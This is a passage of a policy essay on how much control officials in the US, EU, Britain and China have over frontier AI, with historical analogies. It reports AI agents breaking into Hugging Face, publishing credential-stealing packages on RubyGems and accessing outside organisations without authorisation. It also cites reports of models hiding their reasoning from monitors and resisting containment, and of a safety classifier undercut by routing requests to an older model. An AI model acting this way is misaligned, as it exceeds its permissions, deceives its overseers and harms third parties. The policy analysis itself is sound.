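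Sacks made the accusation in October 2025, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of the technology. Sacks accused the company of fear-mongering and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later that start-ups were among the company's most important customers and that it had no reason to harm them. He also pointed out that SB 53, the California AI safety law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

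The exemption is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, but it doesn't rule out that Anthropic wanted an advantage over its larger rivals. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that big companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to bear the same costs. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans, but it can't have given Anthropic much of an advantage over OpenAI and Google, because all three were already publishing theirs.

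If Anthropic had a strategy to capture the federal government, it failed. Within nine months of Sacks's post, the administration had labelled the company a security risk and shut down its newest models. Sacks's claim is stronger at the state level, where California and New York passed AI safety laws despite opposition from much of the industry.

The other part of the claim concerns donor-funded staff in government. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit group, was funding fellows in congressional offices and in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments. Much of its money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics told Politico that the fellows directed attention to hypothetical catastrophes and away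 from present harms such as discrimination, and that this suited the leading AI companies. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Horizon denied that it was pushing an agenda.

Outside money for government posts is not new or limited to AI safety. Scientific societies have paid for fellows in Congress since the 1970s, and one expert Wei and colleagues interviewed said some government roles have no funding unless a third party provides it. Companies sometimes pay for such roles too. It is also unclear which way technically trained staff push policy. Another interviewee thought they made congressional offices less likely to adopt the most extreme regulations.

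The evidence that the advocates influenced the Biden administration is better. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND, a research organisation that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft Biden's executive order on AI. A few months later the administration chose Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, to lead safety work at the new AI Safety Institute. The order's reporting requirement and the institute's testing programme were close to what many advocates wanted.

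But the advocates' influence didn't last, and they lost most of their access when the administration changed. Trump revoked Biden's AI order, and Lutnick narrowed the AI Safety Institute's mission and dropped "safety" from its name. If advocates had captured the institute, it should have been able to resist at least some of these changes, or its supporters elsewhere in government should have protected it.

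The government now tests the most capable models before release, as the advocates wanted, and the institute's narrower mission still includes hacking and biological weapons, two of the dangers that worry them most. That doesn't mean the advocates caused the policy. The Trump administration had largely ignored them for more than a year and changed course only within weeks of Anthropic announcing Mythos. Anthropic chose how to present that model, and a sceptic might call the announcement more fear-mongering. But Mythos had found real flaws in widely used software, so officials had good reason to worry about what attackers could do with it.

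## How much control do officials have in the EU, Britain and China?

European Union law lets officials take a frontier model off the market, though they haven't yet done so. Britain has no such law, and its officials test models only when companies agree. In China, a company can't offer a chatbot to the public until officials approve it.

| | European Union | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The AI Act | No law on frontier models | Rules on algorithms (2022) and generative AI (2023) |
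| What officials can demand | Documents, answers and access to the model, including its weights | Whatever companies agree to | A security assessment, registration, and details of the training data and algorithm |
| Can they stop a release? | Yes, but developers don't need approval first | No | Yes, for services offered to the Chinese public |
| What they have done | Sent information requests | Tested models and published some results | Approved hundreds of services |
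| Who can overrule them | Commissioners and the EU courts | Ministers | The Communist Party leadership, and courts on paper |

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Act imposes heavier duties on models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

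The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, the EU's executive. *Article 55*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also requires the developer to assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and hacking. The risks include biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But a developer that has done all this can release its model without asking anyone's permission.

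The AI Office, a department of the Commission, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* give the current text of its main powers, which work roughly in this order:

1. The Office asks for documents or information. It must state the legal basis, the purpose and the deadline.
2. If the answers aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
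3. It can "request" that the developer comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding.
4. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules or ignores a request. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Christoph (2026) calculated in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that a 3% penalty would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. A "request" backed by that penalty is effectively an order.

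The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) filled in the details in July. Evaluators can ask for the model's weights and source code, and for as much access as the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logging of what they do with the model. This prevents the developer from using the logs to learn what is in the tests, but it also leaves the developer without its own record of what officials did.

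The Commission's strongest power, contained in the same regulation, is to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer seems at first sight to have broken the Act. That is the closest European equivalent to what Howard Lutnick did to Fable 5. A developer could object that the AI Act told the Commission only to write "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for its proceedings, and that blocking a product goes well beyond that. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model. The courts may eventually have to decide who is right.

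Before the Commission fines a developer, it must send its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and show the developer the documents it relied on. The developer can also challenge the independence of an outside expert. But the right to see the file begins only when the Commission sends its preliminary findings, which would be too late to help a developer fight an emergency block.

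The EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, and a developer can ask them to annul other binding decisions. They can also suspend a decision while they consider the case. Their powers of review are much stronger than those of US courts over export controls, but the process can be very slow. In 2009 the Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion for anti-competitive conduct, and Intel finally won its challenge in 2024.

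### How the AI Office has used its powers

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the Office's first choice, with formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it got the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Accounts of their scale differ. Borak (2026) counted more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* explains that the figure of 30 refers to questions about copyright, and that a smaller group of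 developers got the questions about security. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, confirmed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* but didn't name the companies.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned developers to get their advanced models under control. He said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Cornelißen thinks this was the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents.

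The incidents were OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's summary in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). The Office asked, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of. In late November, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) still described the matter as questioning. By early December, the Commission had announced no fine, restriction or recall.

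The European Commission's AI Office has asked how companies develop and test their models, which US officials mostly haven't done in public, but it hasn't made any company change a release date. It may not have the staff to do much more. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reported that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament the Office employs more than 140 people, with just over 40 in its AI safety unit. Christoph cites a study that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, described criticism within the EU of the pace and funding of enforcement.

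The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, shortly before enforcement began. The change that drew most of the attention delayed rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027 or August 2028. The amendments didn't delay the AI Office's powers over frontier models, and they expanded its remit. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Office alone now supervises most products that a company builds on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, and AI systems within the largest online platforms. National regulators still supervise some areas, including banking and law enforcement.

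The Commission had proposed giving its own department more to do, a pattern William Niskanen would have recognised. But the proposal needed the consent of an elected parliament and the member governments, and they didn't give the Commission the budget he would have predicted. The new law entitles the Office to "adequate resources", but only "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the people who set the budget can still refuse to fund it.

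### Who wrote the code of practice?

The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but leaves most of the detail to a code of practice. Drafting began in September 2024 under the AI Office, with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups, according to Agence Europe's *EU AI Office launches work on its code of practice*. Independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused.

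Meta complained of technocratic overreach. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code went far beyond what the Act required. The people who wrote it were unelected, and companies that don't sign it face more scrutiny. The Commission's guidelines promise signatories "increased trust", while other companies can expect more requests for information and must explain in more detail how they comply. The code resembles the "regulatory dark matter" that the Competitive Enterprise Institute complains about, because it is voluntary but refusing it has consequences, except that the Commission published those consequences in advance.

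Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, made the opposite complaint, that the large developers got their own workshops with the chairs while most other participants had far less chance to be heard. Groups representing authors and publishers also thought the copyright chapter was too weak.

These complaints are compatible, since unelected experts can write a demanding text and still listen mostly to the companies. But better access doesn't prove capture. Meta had the same privileged access as its competitors and still rejected the result.

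The July amendments weaken the charge of overreach. They describe the code as having "limited legal effect" and remove the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal implementing act. A company can comply with the AI Act without following the code. To impose a fine, the Commission must prove that the company breached the Act, not just the code.

### How one definition limits the Office

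OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, but it may not have had to. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that the duty to report depends on what counts as a "serious incident". The Act lists four kinds:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
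- serious harm to property or the environment

About 700 AI agents attacked another company's servers, but on a literal reading this was not a serious incident under EU law. Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure, nobody was hurt, and there is no public evidence of a serious breach of fundamental rights. That leaves harm to property, but lawyers generally take "property" here to mean physical objects, and the attack damaged none.

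The gap is an accident of drafting. The EU originally wrote the Act for AI systems with a particular purpose, such as software that sorts job applications. It added the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out but never adapted the definition.

The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that also count "serious cybersecurity breaches". The code of practice has similar wording. LawAI finds this reading persuasive, because reporting is meant to tell regulators about dangers they can't see for themselves. But neither document binds a court.

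A second problem is that the Act applies mainly to models on the EU market. An internal model that OpenAI didn't intend to release was behind most of the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released it on 9 July, while the incident was under way. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the Act, including what the internal model did. If the internal model had acted alone, the duty to report would have been much more doubtful.

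Lawyers quoted by Constantin go further and say the Act's research exemption puts testing entirely outside the Act. That is hard to reconcile with Article 55, which requires developers to address risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its sale. Some legal scholars propose a compromise in which a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start, but the Office can act only after the launch.

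In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a library of code for programmers, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident, and it hasn't said whether it reported a June break-in at an Australian government health portal. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason OpenAI didn't report the RubyGems incident. If the Commission fined the company over it, OpenAI could argue in court that the Act's definition didn't cover what happened, and it might well win.

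Lutnick's export control powers are much broader, so he didn't have this problem in June. The AI Office has to fit each case to words that the Parliament and the member governments chose. It can revise its guidelines, but only the legislators can change the definition. This is frustrating when the words are badly chosen, but it also stops officials from deciding for themselves how far their power extends.

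### Britain tests models by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory powers. The government created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within its science and technology department, and said it was not a regulator. The institute tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking and looks for ways around their safeguards. Companies decide whether to provide a model, how early to do so, and how much access to give. If the testers find something alarming, they can tell the company and ministers, but they can't order anyone to delay a release.

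Labour promised before the 2024 election to regulate the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The new government repeated the promise more vaguely that July, then put off the bill. Parliament doesn't appear to have passed one since. Ministers can use the National Security and Investment Act 2021 to block the sale of a British AI company to a hostile buyer, but that power doesn't let them control what the company releases.

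Even so, the institute gets a lot of access. British testers helped probe Fable's safeguards before its launch in June, while the EU waited months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The comparison is a little unfair, because the AI Office's power to demand access began only in August. Still, a company may find it easier to show an unfinished model to testers who can't fine it. The British institute is also much better funded than CAISI, and its findings are useful to developers.

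This arrangement is weak because it depends on the companies' goodwill. A company that disliked the institute's findings could legally provide its next model a week before launch instead of a month. The testers therefore have some reason to avoid embarrassing the companies, though they have published detailed results on how well models such as Mythos can carry out cyber attacks. Britain's civil servants are among the best-informed officials in the world on frontier models, but they can't stop one, so Britain is a poor example of civil servants taking over AI.

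### China requires approval first

China regulates AI services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers any general chatbot. Since 2022 it has required companies to register the algorithms behind these services with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, added a security assessment.

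In China, a company normally applies to its provincial cyberspace office. It submits its own assessment of the model, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Local officials try out the model, and the national regulator makes the final decision. Officials can also inspect a service after launch and require the company to explain its training data and how its algorithm works.

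The rules call this an assessment and a filing, not a licence, but Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, argues that it became a licensing regime when regulators began to withhold approval until a model satisfied them on safety and ideology. Loesel was writing to warn the White House against reviewing models before release, so he had a reason to stress how a light requirement can grow. But the experience of Baidu, one of the first applicants, supports him. It presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 and could open it to the general public only at the end of August, when regulators granted the first approvals.

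China's regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 and 346 by March 2025, and the total has probably grown considerably since. Companies that build an app on an approved model go through a simpler local registration. The approval system hasn't amounted to a ban, and Chinese developers have stayed close to the American frontier under it.

Much of the assessment is about politics. The 2023 measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert the state or damages national unity. Under a 2024 technical standard, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers in a sample must be acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with a refusal rate of at least 95%, and another 500 that it should answer, with a refusal rate of no more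 than 5%. The last group includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to talk about politics.

Few of the standard's 31 risks have much to do with hacking or biological weapons. The system gives officials extensive control over what a chatbot may write, but it isn't designed mainly to address the dangers that worry American and European regulators.

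China's approval requirement also has limits. The 2023 measures don't apply to research, or to services that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China. DeepSeek can train a model without this approval and publish the weights for foreigners to download. But officials have other ways to influence a Chinese company, and a founder would probably comply with a request from the party even if the measures didn't require it.

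### Which system gives officials the most control?

China comes closest to control by officials, because companies there need permission before they can offer a model to the public. The regulator is also the office of a Communist Party commission headed by Xi Jinping. A company can sue a government agency under Chinese law, but the courts answer to the same party, so a judge is very unlikely to overrule the regulator on a political question.

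China does better than the United States on one measure of accountability, because developers can look up the pass mark for their chatbots, whereas the NSA's threshold is classified. But China's published criteria provide less accountability than they could, because they include phrases as vague as "core socialist values" and no independent body can rule that an official has misapplied them.

The EU comes nearest to accountable control. The AI Act is a statute, its main criteria are public, officials must explain their requests, and companies can go to an independent court. Its weakest point is the independence of the decision-maker. The Commission investigates a developer, judges it and sets the fine. It also promotes Europe's AI industry and negotiates trade with Washington, so it could be lenient with Mistral to help the industry, or with OpenAI to help the negotiations.

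The AI Office also looks more like the permanent bureaucracy that critics fear than anything in the American cases. Many of its staff will outlast the commissioners they serve and know far more about the models than the commissioners do. But the commissioners are responsible for the formal decisions, and the Parliament can dismiss them as a group.

European officials have much clearer powers than American officials but have so far had less effect on frontier models, so the EU's safeguards have not been tested hard. A harder test will come if the Commission uses its emergency power to block a popular model and the developer asks a court that week to suspend the order.

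## How would unaccountable official power affect AI safety?

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through human misuse or by escaping human control. Officials who can stop a release might reduce both dangers even if nobody can check their work, since blocking a dangerous model can prevent harm even when it is done in secret. But unchecked power also affects how officials judge models and what companies are willing to tell them, which could make AI more dangerous.

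### Approval as a reward or a punishment

Officials who don't have to explain themselves can approve or block a model for reasons unrelated to its risks. The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples. The administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a trusted partner before an election. Or a president could hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's, perhaps a rival his family had invested in.

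These would mainly be abuses of political power, but they would also harm safety. A company that thinks White House connections matter more than test results will spend its money on lobbyists instead of testers, and a well-connected company could release a model with weak safeguards. There is no public evidence that officials have cleared or blocked a model as a favour. The closest case is Anthropic's supply chain designation, which came after it refused to drop its two restrictions, one of which it had defended on safety grounds. Other developers may have concluded that some safety limits are too expensive to keep.

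Londoño expects that a formal licensing agency, an "FDA for AI", would probably also punish companies that were out of political favour. But he notes that its officials would have to publish reasons that scientists could criticise and companies could appeal against, so an official with a grudge would at least need a pretext that could withstand that scrutiny.

### Criteria that outsiders can't correct

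Nobody yet knows how to measure the danger of an AI model well. After the Fable shutdown, Anthropic complained that the industry had no objective way to describe how severe a jailbreak is and that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act". It proposed scoring each jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond what existing tools can do?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
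- How much work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily could someone else find it?

According to Anthropic, the technique that Amazon reported would score low on the first question because weaker models could do the same things. Critics can challenge this scale because Anthropic has published it. They might object, for example, that a technique hard to find today could be widely available online next week. They can't challenge the NSA's threshold this way because it is classified. If the NSA's testers gave a model too little time or the wrong tools, they might underestimate its abilities for years, and no university researcher would be able to point out the mistake.

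American drug regulation is a useful comparison because outsiders could see what the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug worked, not just that it was safe. It also removed the time limit on the FDA's decisions and gave the agency control over clinical trials. The old safety rules had already kept thalidomide off the American market, although doctors had given it to thousands of patients as an experimental drug.

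Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To rule out other causes, he modeled the number of new drugs using prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. The model predicted about 41 a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole decline to the 1962 drug law. He estimated that patients lost far more by going without useful new drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, a net loss equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

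That estimate left out any effect on safety. The FDA raised other objections at Senate hearings in 1973. According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, officials argued that the decline had started before 1962 and that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed steady. Peltzman's model had already allowed for the earlier decline. The point about important drugs is more serious, because patients lose little if a company drops a minor variant of an existing pill. Peltzman replied that the FDA's list of important drugs was subjective, and that an unpublished version of it showed a significant fall. Officials also said that nobody could put a dollar value on a child born without arms or legs, but then declared, without measuring either, that the benefits of regulation far outweighed the costs.

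William Wardell, a pharmacologist, was taken more seriously because he compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States one by one. He concluded that British patients had gained from getting effective drugs sooner and suffered little from extra side effects. FDA staff told Seidman that a single official, who distrusted everything the companies said, had been able to block heart drugs. The agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. In 1974 the head of its drugs bureau withdrew the agency's earlier claim that American patients were missing nothing.

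The FDA's commissioner complained that he couldn't find a single congressional hearing into the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings into its approvals were too frequent to count. That is strong evidence that approvers are biased against approval. But in correcting this bias, managers used improper and sometimes unlawful methods to sideline reviewers who were hostile to the drug industry, according to a federal investigation.

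The drug case suggests that an agency with a statute, published rules and regular hearings can still be too cautious for years. It doesn't prove that approval before release does more harm than good, because an economist on the staff of a federal review panel concluded that nobody could make a firm judgement about the law's overall effect on consumers. Seidman couldn't establish that Wardell's work caused the FDA to change, but Wardell could at least make his case because he knew which drugs Americans couldn't buy. If officials secretly hold back an AI model, outsiders may not know it exists.

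### Agencies that want the models themselves

The NSA and the Defense Department have uses for the models they might judge, which could bias their judgment. An agency that relies on a model may overlook its faults, while one that wants an advantage over everyone else may exaggerate the danger of releasing it.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is the classic American example of an agency with this kind of conflict. In 1954 Congress gave it the job of both encouraging civilian nuclear power and keeping it safe. The AEC was also responsible for making nuclear weapons.

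In the mid-1960s, electricity companies began ordering much larger reactors. Engineers worried that if a cooling pipe broke and the emergency cooling failed, the core of a large reactor could melt its way out of the containment building. The AEC had planned a test reactor to study such accidents. But its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, recounts in its official history that the AEC diverted money from this and other safety research to the fast breeder, a new type of reactor it badly wanted to build. The AEC's own regulatory staff objected to the diversion.

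Small-scale tests in late 1970 and early 1971 then went badly. Steam pressure blocked the emergency cooling water, and about 90% of it flowed through the break without reaching the core. The simulated core was only 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the tests didn't show that a real cooling system would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the tests secret from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. It was asking President Nixon to support the breeder at the time, and a safety scandal could have lost it votes in Congress. The AEC issued interim rules before its task force had finished studying the problem. When news of the tests got out, the Union of Concerned Scientists attacked the rules as vague, and scientists at the AEC's laboratories shared some of the group's doubts.

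The AEC did consider safety. Its regulators took the test results into account, and the interim rules would have forced some plants to run at lower temperatures. But the agency acted hastily to avoid a public argument, and lost much of its credibility as a result.

By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should promote and regulate it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act that October, and two new agencies replaced the Atomic Energy Commission in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). One took over safety, and the other took over energy research and weapons. An accident still happened in 1979, when about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, although the plant released little dangerous radiation.

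An intelligence agency that relied on an AI model and then found it behaving deceptively would face a choice much like the AEC's, because it might lose the model if it reported the problem. It could also hide the problem more easily, since its results would already be classified. But an agency that uses a model every day may notice faults that a tester would miss, and generals have good reason to want systems that follow orders.

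### Why a company might stop reporting flaws

Officials learn much of what they know about frontier models from the companies that build them. If honest reports lead to unpredictable punishment, companies may send fewer of them.

Suppose, using illustrative figures, that a company finds a flaw in its model. If it tells officials, there is a 20% chance that they will suspend the model, which would cost $500 million, so the expected cost of reporting is $100 million. If it hides the flaw, there is a 10% chance that it will be caught and pay a $500 million penalty, so the expected cost of hiding it is $50 million. A company that cared only about money would therefore hide the flaw.

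Reporting becomes the cheaper choice when

chance of suspension × cost of suspension < chance of discovery × penalty for hiding

Any one of the four numbers can reverse the result if it changes enough.

| Change | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $50 million | Hiding |
| Chance of suspension falls to 5% | $25 million | $50 million | Reporting |
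| Suspension is shorter and costs $200 million | $40 million | $50 million | Reporting |
| Chance of discovery rises to 25% | $100 million | $125 million | Reporting |
| Penalty for hiding rises to $1.5 billion | $100 million | $150 million | Reporting |

Reporting and hiding would have the same expected cost if the chance of suspension fell to 10%, the cost of a suspension fell to $250 million, the chance of discovery rose to 20%, or the penalty rose to $1 billion. Smaller changes can also be enough in combination. If the chance of suspension fell to 15% and the chance of discovery rose to 16%, the expected cost would be $75 million for reporting and $80 million for hiding.

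Raising the penalty would make companies more honest about the flaws they find, but it would also give them a stronger reason not to look for any. Suppose a company that never tests has only a 2% chance of paying the penalty. At the original $500 million, not looking has an expected cost of $10 million, which is $40 million less than finding the flaw and hiding it. If the penalty rises to $1.5 billion, not looking costs $30 million, which is $70 million less than finding the flaw and reporting it. Cutting the chance of suspension to 5% instead would shrink the advantage of not looking to $15 million. Even then, someone would have to make the company test its models, or test them for it.

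In practice, companies have to guess these numbers. If officials can suspend a model within hours and have never said how they treat promptly reported flaws, a cautious company will assume that reporting a flaw will get its model suspended. Unaccountable power therefore discourages reporting even if officials intend to be lenient.

The calculation leaves out the lawsuits and lost customers that an unfixed flaw can lead to, and the many employees who would refuse to hide one. A company might also fix the flaw quietly, which would protect its own users but leave other developers' models exposed to the same trick.

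There is little evidence so far that the Fable shutdown has made American developers more secretive. Anthropic invited security researchers to submit any jailbreaks they found in Fable, although it had strong reason to look cooperative at the time. Amazon's researchers found the flaw that led to the shutdown, so the chance of discovery may be well above 10% for a popular model. A developer might respond by denying a rival's researchers access to its next model.

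### What officials can do that companies can't

Officials with few checks on them can act quickly, which matters in an emergency. An emergency justifies postponing a review of their decision, but the review should still take place.

Intelligence agencies also know things that companies don't. A developer can measure how well its model writes an attack, but it may not know whether a foreign spy service already has something better. Without government help, companies may also be unable to stop determined states from stealing a model's weights, according to a RAND report cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). Fear of theft was reportedly one reason for the request to pause cryptography research, and it is hard to see how officials could have explained that request fully in public.

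The best argument for official power is probably coordination. A company that delays a model for extra testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so each has a reason to hurry even if all of them would prefer to slow down. Officials can make everyone wait. Some industry leaders seem to want this. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that Sam Altman publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. But coordination works only if officials treat similar models alike. In June they took Anthropic's best models offline and left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on sale, which gave OpenAI an advantage and did nothing to stop companies from racing.

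The safeguards Anthropic added to Fable 5 before its return are only weak evidence that official pressure improves safety. When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic lists among the models that could reproduce the Amazon results. Unless Opus 4.8 has similar safeguards, the block does very little to hinder an attacker.

Ordinary users lost more. CyberScoop expected the new restrictions to make Fable even harder to use for defensive security work. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports complaints that the model now refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks. The biology refusals may have had nothing to do with the government, since the dispute was about hacking.

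The shutdown may have had more useful side effects. Anthropic began writing its jailbreak scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and set up a team to monitor reports of new jailbreaks around the clock. Those steps could matter if someone finds a much worse flaw. But the companies could have taken them without an export ban, and Anthropic says it had already doubled its safeguards staff in the month before the launch.

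### When officials leave safety to the company

The Boeing 737 MAX is a warning about the opposite problem, in which officials had too little independence from the company they were supposed to check. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without the pilots' command. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two. In both crashes the sensor gave a false reading, and the software repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it.

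Congress had required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let manufacturers carry out part of the certification of their own planes. A 2020 report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's mistaken technical assumptions, its secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributed to regulatory capture. FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing also withheld important test data from the agency, including a simulated MCAS failure that a test pilot had found "catastrophic", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Good Morning America reported the committee chairman's complaint that the plane had complied with the rules and still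 wasn't safe.

The first crash also shows how dangerous an unreported problem can be. The day before, the same plane had the same fault on another flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit realised that flipping two switches would cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving, and the crew landed safely. The captain recorded the warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches, so the next crew never learned that they had saved the plane.

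This is good evidence that safety agencies need experts who don't depend on the companies they oversee, and a warning against letting AI developers choose their own auditors. It is weaker evidence for giving officials unaccountable power. The FAA could already refuse to certify a plane, and some of its experts had raised objections. More secrecy would only have made it easier for their managers to overrule them.

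### Would unaccountable companies be worse?

If officials don't decide when a model is safe, executives will, and they are also unelected. Reports from late 2026 strengthen this objection. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest models could be released safely. Some of the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Researchers said the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false "cover story" to the people monitoring them. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first.

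These sources are anonymous and disagree with each other. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. But they know more about the unreleased models than almost anyone outside the companies. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it had delayed the training of a recent model to improve security and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, but no outsider can enforce either company's promise.

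Executives would fail most of the accountability tests. They can rewrite their own safety policies, the public can't appeal against a release, and executives profit from releases without bearing most of the harm if one goes wrong. But an executive can't threaten a competitor with prison or take its product off the market, and an official's mistake can affect every developer at once.

Unaccountable officials may not be a good check on companies, though the objection would be decisive if they were. An official who reviews a model in secret depends on the company for much of his information, and outsiders can't tell whether he asked any difficult questions. His approval might even protect the company, which could tell customers and courts that the government had cleared the model.

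Both companies have also debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. If they did, officials who review models just before release would never see the most powerful ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### Should the government build the models itself?

A government-run project would give officials control over development as well as release. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. Hastings-Woodhouse examines how to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether it is a good idea. She suggests the government might not need to nationalise any company, because it could use the Defense Production Act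 to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, although whether the law allows this is disputed.

The safety argument for a single project is that it could pause without losing ground to an American competitor, and that the government could guard it like a weapons laboratory. But the project would still be competing with China, and beating China would probably be its main purpose. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants the project's leaders to keep the option of giving up the race if they find they can't control what they are building. She warns that a careless project could damage national security more than leaving development to companies would.

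Her proposals include:

- a board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress to block the training of new models
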